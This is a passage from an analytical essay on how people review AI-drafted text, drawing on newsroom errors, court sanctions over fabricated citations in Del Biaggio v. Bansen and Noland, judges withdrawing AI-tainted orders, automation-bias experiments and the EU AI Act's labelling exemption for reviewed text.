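None of this proves that the articles are wrong. Hobson (2026), in *Quartz after the obituary*, points out that the number of articles is weak evidence about their accuracy, and that the software that classified two of them as entirely AI-generated and a third as mostly so is not conclusive. The writer may also have worked a longer day, or the byline may cover more than one person's work. It is easier to judge whether readers can hold the writer to account. The site gives no biography or email address for the writer, so a reader who spots an error has no direct way to report it to them. Hobson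 suggests that cheap articles may help to pay for Quartz's original journalism, such as its newsletters and a podcast. In that case, the website's readers would be exposed to the errors while much of the benefit went to other readers.

Newsquest, a British publisher of local papers, also employs AI-assisted reporters but places them in its local newsrooms. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reports that these reporters spend half a day a week on AI literacy training. Sitting near colleagues who know the town may improve accuracy more than the training does, since general instruction about AI did little to help the doctors in the trial Sánchez cites.

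Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that the American news site experimented with having AI write "cheats", which are 150-word news summaries. The trial had guardrails, but an error got through. Most people can read 150 words in about 40 seconds, so the length of the text is unlikely to be why the error was missed. Most of the work in reviewing such a short summary is checking whether it is true. An error can start in the source story, the AI's draft or a later edit, so the error alone doesn't show which guardrail failed. It also doesn't show how many other errors the guardrails stopped.

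### Where published mistakes got past review

Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a running list of AI mistakes in the news for Press Gazette. Many of the cases can be sorted by where the review failed:

| Where the review failed | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nobody at the outlet checked the content | Invented books in the *Chicago Sun-Times*; a fact box in Denmark's *Politiken* |
| The writer did not compare the AI's output with the source | False quotations in the *New York Times*, Ars Technica and Denmark's *Berlingske* |
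| Editors worked on the text but did not verify who had written it | *Science*; Canada's *Policy Options* |
| Nobody read the final copy carefully | Chatbot remarks left in the *Telegraph* and *Marie Claire Australia* |
| Editors worked on AI drafts and left errors in | CNET |

Some cases belong in more than one row. *Wired* published a fabricated story by a freelancer who did not exist, and admitted that it had not properly fact-checked the story or had a senior editor edit it.

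The cases in the first row provide little evidence of how well people review, because no proper review took place. The *Sun-Times* printed an outside supplier's supplement that its own editors had not read. *Politiken* has a tool that builds fact boxes from the paper's archive, but someone used an open AI tool instead. Nobody checked the result, which got the subject's books and prizes wrong.

In May 2026 the *New York Times* admitted that words it had attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, were an AI's summary of his views. The writer was the paper's Canada bureau chief, according to CJR, so seniority and knowledge of the country did not prevent the error. At Ars Technica, a senior reporter who covered AI pasted a blog post into ChatGPT, ended up with paraphrases instead of the blogger's words, and did not check them against the post. Both journalists had written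 their stories, but an AI had supplied the quotations. Reviewers who did the original work have an advantage only in checking the parts they did themselves. Searching the original text for the quoted words takes seconds and would very likely have exposed both errors.

In 2024 a newspaper in Cody, Wyoming, published false quotations in articles by a new reporter who had used AI. Fortune (2024) reported that the paper's editor, Chris Bacon, took the blame for failing to catch them, writing that "it was my job". Taking responsibility was honourable, but Bacon could not have recognised the quotations as false by reading them closely. To check a quotation, an editor who was not at the interview has to ask for the notes or ring the person quoted.

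Even a thorough edit may miss copied or AI-written material. *Science* removed an article after discovering that its author had impersonated a real freelancer, Caroline Williams, and had apparently used AI. The real Williams, who says she saw the original draft, called it "dry, clunky and badly written" and said that several rounds of editing had made it publishable. But the editors did not discover that two of the quotations came from other writers' published stories. By improving the prose, they may even have removed signs that would have made readers suspicious.

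Leftover chatbot remarks, by contrast, are errors that anyone who reads the page can see. The *Telegraph* published a story about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that included an offer of "two additional subheads" halfway down. Such a remark shows that nobody read the final version properly, though the facts may still have been checked. The publisher of *Marie Claire Australia* said that its reporter had used AI only to refine the wording, which its policy allows.

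Even when an article has been checked, its byline may name someone who cannot answer for it. In September 2026, Cleveland.com published an article under the name of a reporter who was on her honeymoon and had neither written nor reviewed it. The site called the byline an error and replaced it with the name of a desk whose work it says staff review and edit. Someone else may have checked the article carefully before it was published.

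Statements that a review took place need checking too. An executive at the publisher of *Elle* in Belgium told VRT News that the company's AI-generated articles had not been through editorial review. The articles now carry a notice that the editorial team reviewed and edited them. The team may have done so later, but a reader can't tell. Such statements may also matter legally, since the EU's AI labelling rule exempts some edited news text.

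In the winter of 2022–23, the technology site CNET published 77 short financial explainers drafted by an AI, an early case and one of the few with a known total. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts. After outsiders found errors in one article, CNET audited all 77 and corrected 41, or 53%. Only a small number needed substantial correction, and the other faults included transposed numbers, incomplete company names and vague wording. The 53% figure is weak evidence about current models, and CNET did not report a similar audit of articles written without AI. The figure also does not measure how well the editors detected errors, because that would require a count of the ones they fixed before publication.

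Tobitt's list can't provide a failure rate because it leaves out the sound articles and the errors that reviewers stopped. A long list could therefore come from careless newsrooms or from a great many careful ones. The list also overrepresents mistakes that outsiders can prove. People know when they have been misquoted, and readers share screenshots of a chatbot's remarks, but a summary that misses the main point will seldom lead to a correction. Invented quotations may dominate the list partly because they are easy to expose.

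A newsroom could estimate its own rate by having people compare a random sample of published summaries with the full stories. If they found no serious errors in n summaries, the true rate would be below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 300 summaries, that limit is

3/300 = 1%.

At 15 to 20 stories a day, Bergens Tidende would have 300 summaries to check in 15 to 20 days.

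## A paralegal's check and a lawyer's signature in Del Biaggio v. Bansen

Lawyers have less choice than newspapers about who checks their AI-drafted text, because court and professional rules govern what they must do before filing a document. On 10 July 2026 the California Court of Appeal applied those rules to a lawyer who had planned to have a paralegal, an assistant without a licence to practise law, check the quotations an AI had given him.

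Reason magazine published long extracts from the court's opinion in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a dispute about legal fees. The paralegal says she verified every source in an early draft of the opening brief, which sets out the arguments for an appeal. Del Biaggio's lawyer, Floyd, then used generative AI to add more quotations during recesses in another client's trial. He says he asked the paralegal to verify them, but she says that after a brief exchange she believed he had already done so. The brief filed with the court contained fictitious quotations on points that mattered to the argument.

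Floyd told the court that his office required a person to verify all AI output against primary sources, a policy that called for substantive review. But nobody checked the late additions, so even a flawless check of the earlier draft by the paralegal could not have caught errors in them. A firm could guard against this by recording beside each citation who compared it with the source, and when. A blank entry would show that a late addition had missed the check.

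The judges thought Floyd should have been suspicious anyway. The AI's quotations made exactly the point he wanted, and one was supposedly from the California Supreme Court 26 years earlier, yet he had found nothing like them when he researched the same issue for the trial court. He also argued that the other trial had left him little time for review. The judges replied that this made it even less appropriate to expect the paralegal to take responsibility for cases he had apparently never seen.

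Floyd learned of the problem when the Bansens, the opposing side, asked the court to penalise him. In his written response, he said only that he deeply regretted "any errors". He did not identify and withdraw the false statements until more than three months later, in a letter sent a few days before the hearing. The court gave him some credit for admitting the unverified use of AI and ordered him to pay the court $1,500. According to the legal blog summary *Appeal Sanctions, Paralegal Time, Reasonableness Of Fees*, he also had to report the matter to the State Bar, which licenses and disciplines California's lawyers. The Bansens received nothing, although they had been the first to point out some of the errors.

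### Why the plan would have failed the court's test

The court objected to the plan itself, beyond the mix-up between the two of them. "This plan would have been inappropriate even if it had not gone awry," the judges wrote, because Floyd never meant to read the cases himself or have another lawyer read them.

If the paralegal had understood the request, she would have failed to find the fictitious quotations and told Floyd, who would presumably have deleted them. But if any of the AI's cases had stayed in the brief, no lawyer would have known whether they supported the argument.

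The scope of this rule is less clear. At one point the opinion refers to Floyd's duty to review "the principal legal authority on which his argument relied", which might allow an assistant to handle minor citations. And since the plan failed, a later court might treat the remark about a successful version as non-binding. I would not advise a firm to rely on either reading, because an earlier California decision applies the duty to every citation.

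The judges did not object to paralegals as such. In the same opinion, they reversed a lower court's refusal to include paralegals' work in the legal fees the losing side owed. California Courts' *Promise to Pay Attorney Fees Includes Paralegal Expenses* (2026) explains that excluding it would have encouraged firms to give the work to more expensive people.

### What a paralegal can check

The earlier decision is the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), the state's first published opinion on AI-fabricated citations. A lawyer had filed an opening brief with 23 quotations from past cases, 21 of them fabricated. Most of the cases were real. These are four of the brief's claims, with what the judges found when they looked:

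| Claim in the brief | What the judges found | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| *Goldstine* imposed sanctions for similar conduct | The case appears not to exist | Search for the case |
| *Heckert* condemned "frivolous litigation tactics" | The words "frivolous" and "tactics" are not in the opinion | Search the opinion |
| *Schimmel* explained a rule on summary judgment, a ruling without a trial | The opinion never mentions summary judgment | Search the opinion |
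| *Peake* called a repeated motion without new facts frivolous | The case was about a frivolous pleading, not a repeated motion | Read the opinion |

A careful paralegal could expose the first three in minutes. A search of *Peake* for "sanctions" would produce matches, but only someone who read the passages would see that they concern something else. An experienced paralegal might do that better than a new lawyer. But the signer still has to judge whether the case supports the argument and whether the argument is worth making.

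The *Noland* brief would have failed even with accurate quotations. It argued that the trial court had no power to consider a second motion for summary judgment, but the California Supreme Court had said the opposite in 2005. Checking only the brief's own citations might not turn up a contrary case, just as checking every figure in the housing note would not turn up the late benefit payments.

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute, shows how separate these checks are. The defendants complained that the opposing brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The lawyer who filed it admitted using AI to revise it without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. This light edit made the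 errors harder to find, because searching for a quotation no longer exposes them.

The lawyer in the California Court of Appeal's *Shayan v. Shakib* (2025) made the opposite defence. He conceded that his quotations were false but argued that they did not misrepresent what the cases had decided. The judges penalised him anyway. According to Daily Journal's *Reasons for AI errors don't matter*, they worried that the false wording could end up in future decisions, and AI errors have appeared in judges' own orders.

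### The duties behind a signature

Floyd had said his protocol followed the State Bar's guidance. The current version, the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requires a lawyer to review all AI output, including analysis and citations, for accuracy before it goes to a court. It also states that competence requires more than removing fabricated material, because the lawyer must keep control of strategy and professional judgement.

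Supervision is a separate duty. Lawyers who manage others must set clear policies on AI, train their staff and make reasonable efforts to ensure that everyone's conduct meets professional standards. A firm could do all this well and still file a brief that no lawyer had checked against the cases, while a lawyer who reads every case personally may have left untrained assistants to use AI on other work.

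Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs and files a document in a US federal court certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on serious reasons for changing it. The inquiry required depends on the circumstances, so the rule is less specific than *Noland*, under which lawyers should file no citation they have not "personally read and verified".

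A lawyer can still sign a filing without checking it properly. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a federal case in Delaware in which the local lawyer received a brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only the other two. In the report's terms, the local lawyer had given accountable sign-off without substantive review. Sparing him a fine rewards candour, though it may also make signing in a hurry seem less risky.

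Like Floyd and his paralegal, a lawyer for the insurer State Farm relied on a check that never happened. She believed that her AI platform was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal database, and checked its own citations. She was mistaken, and nonexistent cases appeared across eight filings, as Brinsa recounts in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*.

The English counterpart is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). A solicitor assisted by a paralegal had instructed a barrister, whose written case cited five fictitious decisions. At an earlier hearing, the judge could not determine whether AI was to blame, but still referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay costs, according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025). The duty to check did not depend on how the errors had arisen. The judge was also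 scathing about the solicitors' description of the fakes as "cosmetic errors".

In June 2025 two more senior judges considered that case together with another and decided against contempt of court proceedings. They also considered the responsibilities of people who had not handled the documents. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that heads of barristers' chambers and law firm partners must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure everyone understands their duties when using AI, and that courts will ask in future cases whether they did. This resembles California's duty to supervise. It matters most for junior staff, because the barrister in *Ayinde* was very junior and may have had little say in how colleagues checked her work.

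### Whether answerability improves checking

These rules assume that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Psychologists began testing this in simulated cockpits in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how large the errors were to begin with. Students tracked a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and an automated aid told half of them what to do. Those students knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not, but they still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions and missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of those same events. Across all 100 events, though, students with the aid responded correctly to 89, compared with 84 for those without it.

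In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a simulated flight task to test whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. An earlier paper from the same group, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), also found less automation bias among people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance.

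In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in a flight simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to work carefully. Lawyers resemble the pilots more than the students because they are already accountable, so another warning may add little.

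A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students who were held accountable. The evidence is promising but thin, and Wilkins notes in a university thesis that little research exists on accountability in work with automation.

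In all these tasks, the correct information was on the same screen. Accountability might help lawyers more, because their main failure in these cases was not opening the source at all. It might also help them less, because opening and reading a case takes far longer than glancing at a gauge.

The size of the consequences presumably matters as well. Let T be the cost to the lawyer of reading the cases, S the cost of a sanction and q the chance that skipping the reading leads to one. Counting only money, reading is worthwhile when

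qS > T.

If the reading takes two hours that the lawyer could otherwise bill at $400 each, and the sanction is $1,500, q would have to exceed 800/1,500, or 53%. If a disciplinary report and lost clients bring the total cost to $40,000, the threshold falls to 2%. These numbers are illustrative, and the State Bar lets lawyers charge clients for time they actually spend reviewing AI output, which lowers T. But on these numbers, the report to the State Bar may do more than the fine to change behaviour. Judges can set a fine that avoids triggering this report. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* describes a fine one cent below the level at which California law requires notice to the State Bar.

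### What counts of fabricated citations can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material in legal filings. It contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. That total can only rise, so it doesn't measure whether the problem is getting worse. The quarterly counts for 2026 have fallen, from 462 to 435 and then 376. The fourth-quarter count is 117 so far, but it covers a little over half the quarter and may grow as more decisions come to light.

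British counts are smaller and use different definitions. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected as well as confirmed cases. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. These problems go beyond fake citations. In one case, a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot draft a victim's statement and asked for it to be as "tear-jerking" as possible.

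Even a rising quarterly count would not show that sanctions fail. If A is the number of AI-assisted filings, f the share with fabricated citations and m the share of those that someone exposes and a court mentions in a decision, the count is

A × f × m.

Suppose there are 10,000 AI-assisted filings in one year, 2% contain fabrications, and a quarter of those are discovered, giving 50 known cases. The next year there are 30,000 such filings. Sanctions have halved the share with fabrications to 1%, but half of those are discovered because opponents now know to look. The number of known cases triples to 150, even though each filing is half as likely to contain a fabrication.

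AI use among lawyers is growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Opposing lawyers may well miss AI errors in a filing, even when they have every reason to look for them. The opposing lawyer in *Noland* told the Daily Journal that he had been too busy with his own briefs to check the other side's citations. The court awarded him no money because he had missed the errors.

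By the same reasoning, the fall in 2026 does not prove that sanctions work. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. Some errors may also have become harder to spot, since a real case that doesn't support the argument attracts less attention than an invented one.

Some judges have gone beyond fines and disqualified lawyers. In a Mississippi fee dispute, a federal judge removed all four lawyers after both sides filed briefs with AI errors, according to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that another judge, in Massachusetts, barred a California lawyer from an insurance case over fictitious or inaccurate citations in three filings and ordered him to pay the other side up to $10,000 in costs. Disqualification is a heavier penalty for the lawyer than Floyd's $1,500,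 but it also burdens clients, who have to find a new lawyer mid-case and may not have known that AI was involved.

Fines and disqualifications for lawyers don't apply to most of the cases in Charlotin's database. Hicks notes that the majority involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. They don't have a licence to lose or a paralegal to ask, and many will not know how to look up a case. A free tool that checks whether a citation exists might help them more than a larger fine would.

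## Court orders drafted with AI by judges' staff

US federal judges fine lawyers for fabricated citations, but law clerks in the judges' own offices, known as chambers, research and draft decisions for them, sometimes with help from student interns. On 23 July 2025, two federal trial judges in unrelated cases, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, each withdrew a decision that contained invented material.

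The judges gave their fullest explanations three months later, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both of them. Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that they answered in letters to the Administrative Office of the US Courts, which supports the federal courts, and that Grassley released the letters on 23 October. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of both his chambers and the law school. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information about the case. Each judge said that an early draft had then gone onto the docket, the court's official record of a case, without the usual review.

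### Errors that the case file would have exposed

Wingate's decision was a temporary restraining order, which briefly stops something until the court can hear both sides properly. It blocked House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. Teachers, students, parents and several organisations had challenged the law in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case* (Robinson, 2026) and *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) list the errors that an appeals court later found in the order.

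| Error in the order of 20 July 2025 | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Eleven plaintiffs who had never been parties, such as the Mississippi Library Association | Compare the names with the complaint |
| Two officials named as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them | Compare the names with the complaint |
| Four quoted phrases that are not in the law, such as "critical race theory" | Search the text of the law |
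| Declarations (written witness statements) from four people who are not in the record | Look through the documents filed in the case |
| A claim, with no evidence, that three universities had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law | Read the evidence filed in the case |
| A 1974 appeals court decision that does not exist | Search a legal database |

Checking the order against the case file would have caught nearly all of these errors, and a new intern could have done most of that work. Looking up the thirteen parties, four phrases, four declarations and one case would take eleven minutes at half a minute each. The full check would take longer, because a reviewer who didn't know which items were wrong would have to look up the genuine ones too, but it would still be a small job for an order that suspends a state law.

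Only the last row required checking anything outside the file, and that check took a search but no legal judgement. Checking Neals's opinion, in a securities lawsuit against the company CorMedix, required more legal research. The opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained fake quotations from them, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. A reviewer can find a fake quotation by searching the earlier opinion, but has to read the decision to discover that the side described as the winner lost.

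In both cases, the lawyers on one side reported the errors. Mississippi's lawyers did so two days after Wingate's order, whereas the defence lawyers in the CorMedix case wrote to Neals 22 days after his opinion. Lawyers can easily spot a wrongly named plaintiff, but they have to look up old cases to see whether a judge has described them correctly. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the state also had an urgent reason to read the order, which stopped it from enforcing its own law. Still, courts have a safeguard that most publishers lack, because the losing side has the documents and a strong reason to study the decision, whereas the tenants who read the housing note don't have the survey.

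### A false citation in the corrected order

On 23 July, Wingate replaced his order with a corrected version, backdated to 20 July, that still cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Five days later, Vance and Bose (2025) reported in *AI ruling?* that they had searched for *Cousins* and that either it did not exist or the citation was wrong. The citation was still in the order when the appeals court heard the appeal more than a year later.

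Wingate's staff were unusually well placed to catch this error. They knew that the order contained invented material, had the state's account of what was wrong, and could expect lawyers and reporters to check the new version closely. They may have addressed only the state's complaints, much as the students in Savoldi and colleagues' translation experiment fixed the gendered words they had heard about and little else. A list of known errors helps reviewers correct a document, but it can also make the rest look sound.

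The state then asked Wingate to explain the errors and put the original order back on the docket, because the appeals court would need a complete record. He declined to do either. The law firm Ropes & Gray quotes his ruling that the court need not "preserve superseded orders containing clerical errors once corrected". ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion* reports that he relied on a procedural rule for correcting clerical mistakes and oversights, and noted that neither side had asked him to change the outcome.

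Wingate wrote in his letter that by "clerical" he meant failures to confirm information, not errors in the core legal reasoning or the result. That description might fit a wrong name in the list of plaintiffs, but it fits the four witness statements and the cancelled programmes much less well. Courts grant such orders partly on evidence of harm, and the statements and programmes were supposed to be part of that evidence.

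Taking down the original also made it harder to find what the correction had missed. The appeals court could compare the two versions only because the state had attached a copy of the first to a later motion. Arrington reports that the judges described themselves in their opinion as "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" for that.

### Whether the usual review would have worked

Both judges say their chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, including a cite-checking tool, and that this draft skipped them. If so, the review procedure was sound and someone posted the wrong file. But the procedure might also have missed the errors even if everyone had followed it.

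The sheer number of errors in Wingate's first order supports his explanation. Finding them would have taken five separate checks: of the parties, the law, the declarations, the evidence about universities, and the cited case. Suppose a mediocre reviewer has a 40% chance of catching the errors in each category, and that the misses are independent. The chance that all five kinds survive one review is

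0.6⁵ = 8%,

and the chance that they survive two is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. The true chances are probably higher, since someone who neglects the list of parties may well neglect the declarations too. But it is hard to believe that several people read this order against the file and noticed nothing.

The detection rate is zero both when a review is skipped and when people open the document and approve it without checking, so the calculation can't distinguish the two. Bloomberg Government's *Judges Admit to AI Use After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) says the letters raise questions about how closely the judges scrutinise documents issued under their names. Neither judge says in his letter whether he had read the draft or who posted it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's press release *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* describes both decisions as orders "that the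 judges approved".

The false citation in the corrected order is harder to blame on a skipped review. A single false citation has a 60% chance of getting past one such reviewer and a 36% chance of getting past two, so an ordinary, imperfect check could easily miss it. A cite-checking tool should also flag this kind of error, so either nobody ran the tool on the corrected version or nobody acted on the result. Wingate's staff either put the corrected version through the usual review, which failed, or skipped the review again just after learning what could happen without it.

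Chambers may also have designed their review without fabrication in mind. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, said in the ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame* that she knew of no judge or clerk who had ever invented a case or a quotation. Reviewers who expect honest drafts from colleagues will look for weak arguments and wrong page numbers. They would have little reason to check whether the plaintiffs were real, and a cite-checking tool would not check that either.

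The two letters should count as roughly one account, because both judges explain the mistake in almost the same words, including the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed," even though their cases are unrelated. Perhaps one judge's staff borrowed from the other's, or both had the same advice. The similar wording does not make the account false. Dated copies of the drafts, with a note of who had checked each one, would be far better evidence, but neither judge mentions any.

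There is less evidence about Neals's opinion. He later issued a final version with a footnote acknowledging that the court had inadvertently released a preliminary draft. None of the reports describes a false citation in the final version, so his explanation faces no obvious problem like the *Cousins* citation. But by then the defence lawyers had told his staff what to look for, so a clean final version would not show that the usual review would have caught the draft's errors unprompted.

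### The appeals court's decision

Wingate later granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked the law until a final ruling. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, and in August 2026 that court told both sides to prepare to argue whether a different judge should take over. At the hearing, Rob McDuff, who represents the teachers and students, conceded that the errors were serious but said it was "not as if AI told Judge Wingate" to grant the restraining order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). One of the appeals judges asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision (Law360, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*).

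The orders alone are not enough to establish whether the errors affected the result. Wingate reached the same result after removing most of them, which might mean they never mattered. But he had already publicly committed to that result, and research on anchoring suggests that a first draft can keep influencing people who know it was faulty.

On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction, which let Mississippi enforce the law again, and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case to another judge. Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" in an opinion that Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined. Reassignment is rare. The Fifth Circuit has two alternative tests for it, and the judges found that this case met both.

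The third judge, Catharina Haynes, agreed with the outcome in a three-sentence concurrence. She joined only the final paragraph of the opinion, which cancels the injunction and sends the case to a new judge. She added that it was important that teachers could still teach students not to discriminate, as set out in Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work. All three judges agreed to take Wingate off the case, but only two endorsed the opinion's harsh criticism of him and its ten pages of instructions on how his successor should read the law.

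The appellate court did not decide whether the law is constitutional. It also relied on Wingate's own account of how the errors arose instead of investigating, so it is still unknown whether review was skipped or inadequate. Fifteen months earlier, in July 2025, the law professor Christina Frohock had told Vance and Bose that the public would probably never know what had happened "unless an appellate court demands it".

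The court did not penalize Wingate, although eight months earlier it had fined a lawyer $2,500 for evasive answers about a brief with 21 errors, according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026). Having the case taken away is a public embarrassment for a judge with 41 years on the bench, but the practical loss falls on the teachers and students, who no longer have an injunction and must argue their case again before a new judge. They might have lost the injunction anyway, because Smith's opinion also faults Wingate's reading of Supreme Court decisions.

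### New checks in chambers

Neals has replaced his spoken ban on generative AI with a written one that covers all clerks and interns. A written rule is harder to misunderstand, but the intern had already broken both Neals's rule and the law school's. A ban may also encourage people to hide their AI use. In Sossavi and colleagues' mammogram study, second readers corrected more errors when they knew whether an AI or a person had done the first reading, and the people who would have reviewed the intern's research didn't know that it came from ChatGPT. Neals also says he has strengthened his several levels of review, but he doesn't describe the changes.

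Wingate's new procedure is more specific. A second law clerk must independently review every draft before it reaches him, and staff must print all the cited cases from the legal database Westlaw and attach them to the final draft. Staff could not have printed the nonexistent *Cousins* case, so its absence would have been visible. The printing requirement is a good check because it doesn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious. It would not have exposed the false plaintiffs, phrases or declarations, because those aren't cases. To catch them, the clerk would also have to attach the first page of the complaint, the text of the law and the list of filed documents.

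The federal courts' guidance leaves such details to each judge. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes interim recommendations that it sent to all federal judges and their staff on 31 July 2025, eight days after the two withdrawals. The recommendations allow use of and experimentation with AI but warn against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases. They say that users should independently verify everything the AI produces and consider whether to disclose their use of it, and that both users and whoever approved the use remain accountable for the work. As the office summarises it, the guidance does not specify whether the judge must read the cited cases or may leave that to a clerk. The California court faulted Floyd's plan for his paralegal on this same question.

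Wingate accepts that it is his job "to ensure the veracity of all cases cited" in his orders, but does not say he will read the printouts himself. An order citing 25 cases of fifteen pages each would produce 375 pages of printouts, and a judge with what he calls a very busy docket is unlikely to read them all. If the second clerk marked the passage the order relies on in each case, Wingate could confirm the quotations in a few minutes and spend the rest of his time on the two or three cases that decide the argument.

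## When human review counts under the EU's AI labelling rule

US federal courts let each judge decide how staff should check an AI-assisted order. In the European Union, the quality of the check on a published text determines whether the publisher must tell readers that AI was involved. This rule, Article 50(4) of the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026.

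Article 50(4) requires "deployers", the organisations and professionals who use an AI system in their work, to disclose when they have used AI to generate or alter text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reproduces the article in full, including an exception for text that has undergone human review or editorial control and for which a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. Both conditions must be met, so a careful expert check does not exempt text if nobody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

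The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* give examples of what the rule covers. Matters of public interest include public services, health, justice, consumer safety and the economy, so the rule would cover the housing note if the city put it on its website. It would not cover a letter to one tenant or a doctor's reply to a patient, because neither is published. A newspaper that uses AI to summarise a reporter's article has to consider the rule, even though a person did the original reporting.

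Article 50(4) doesn't require anyone to review AI text. Under this rule, the city could publish the note with all five faults if it put a label such as the EU's "AI" icon near the headline. A properly reviewed text needs no label, so readers who don't see one can't tell whether a person wrote the text, AI wrote it and someone checked it, or the publisher wrongly assumed that the exception applied.

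### What the Commission accepts as review

The Commission published the final guidelines on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the rule took effect. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* points out that they are not binding. A court could therefore read the article differently, but the Commission intends the guidelines to shape how national authorities enforce it.

In the guidelines, human review means that one or more people with relevant subject knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine a text's substance. They must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or editorial body exercises control in practice and has the authority to approve, alter or reject the substance on grounds such as accuracy and the trustworthiness of the sources.

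Neither definition mentions seniority. A junior employee with a degree in public health could review an article about vaccines, but a managing editor who knows nothing about the subject might not qualify.

Correcting spelling or grammar does not count as human review, nor does cursory approval, a purely procedural check, an automated review or merely having an editorial policy. None of these requires a person to consider whether the text is true, so the light edit of the housing note would not count. The Commission also rules out having a second AI system review and edit the articles before a person checks the grammar.

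The final version is stricter than the draft on which the Commission consulted in May:

| Point | May draft | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| What a reviewer needs | Relevant competence and professional judgement | Relevant knowledge and professional judgement |
| Fact-checking | Mentioned only under editorial control | A minimum requirement of human review |
| Automated review | Missing from the list of inadequate checks | On the list |
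| AI changes after approval | Not covered | End the exception if they are substantive |
| Public contact for editorial responsibility | A person or organisation | A person, an organisation or a function |

The change from "competence" to "knowledge" will probably make little difference. The fact-checking requirement matters more. A knowledgeable person could have met the draft's definition by reading an article attentively and finding it plausible, and fluent AI text is often plausible even when it is wrong.

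Of the five conditions for meaningful oversight, the final guidelines cover competence and answerability. They also imply access to sources, since reviewers can't check facts without them. They require authority to refuse only where the publisher relies on editorial control, and they set no minimum review time. They don't explicitly mention slant or omissions. Examining the substance should include checking for both, but the housing summary that focused on 8 protesting households and left out 90 late benefit payments would pass a fact-check.

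### AI changes after approval

Suppose an editor checks and approves a long article, and a colleague then has AI cut it to 150 words for the website's front page. The shorter version counts as AI-generated text, and the editor's approval doesn't cover it. The publisher has to review the shorter version or label it. The fictitious quotations in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen* also entered the brief after the paralegal had checked it.

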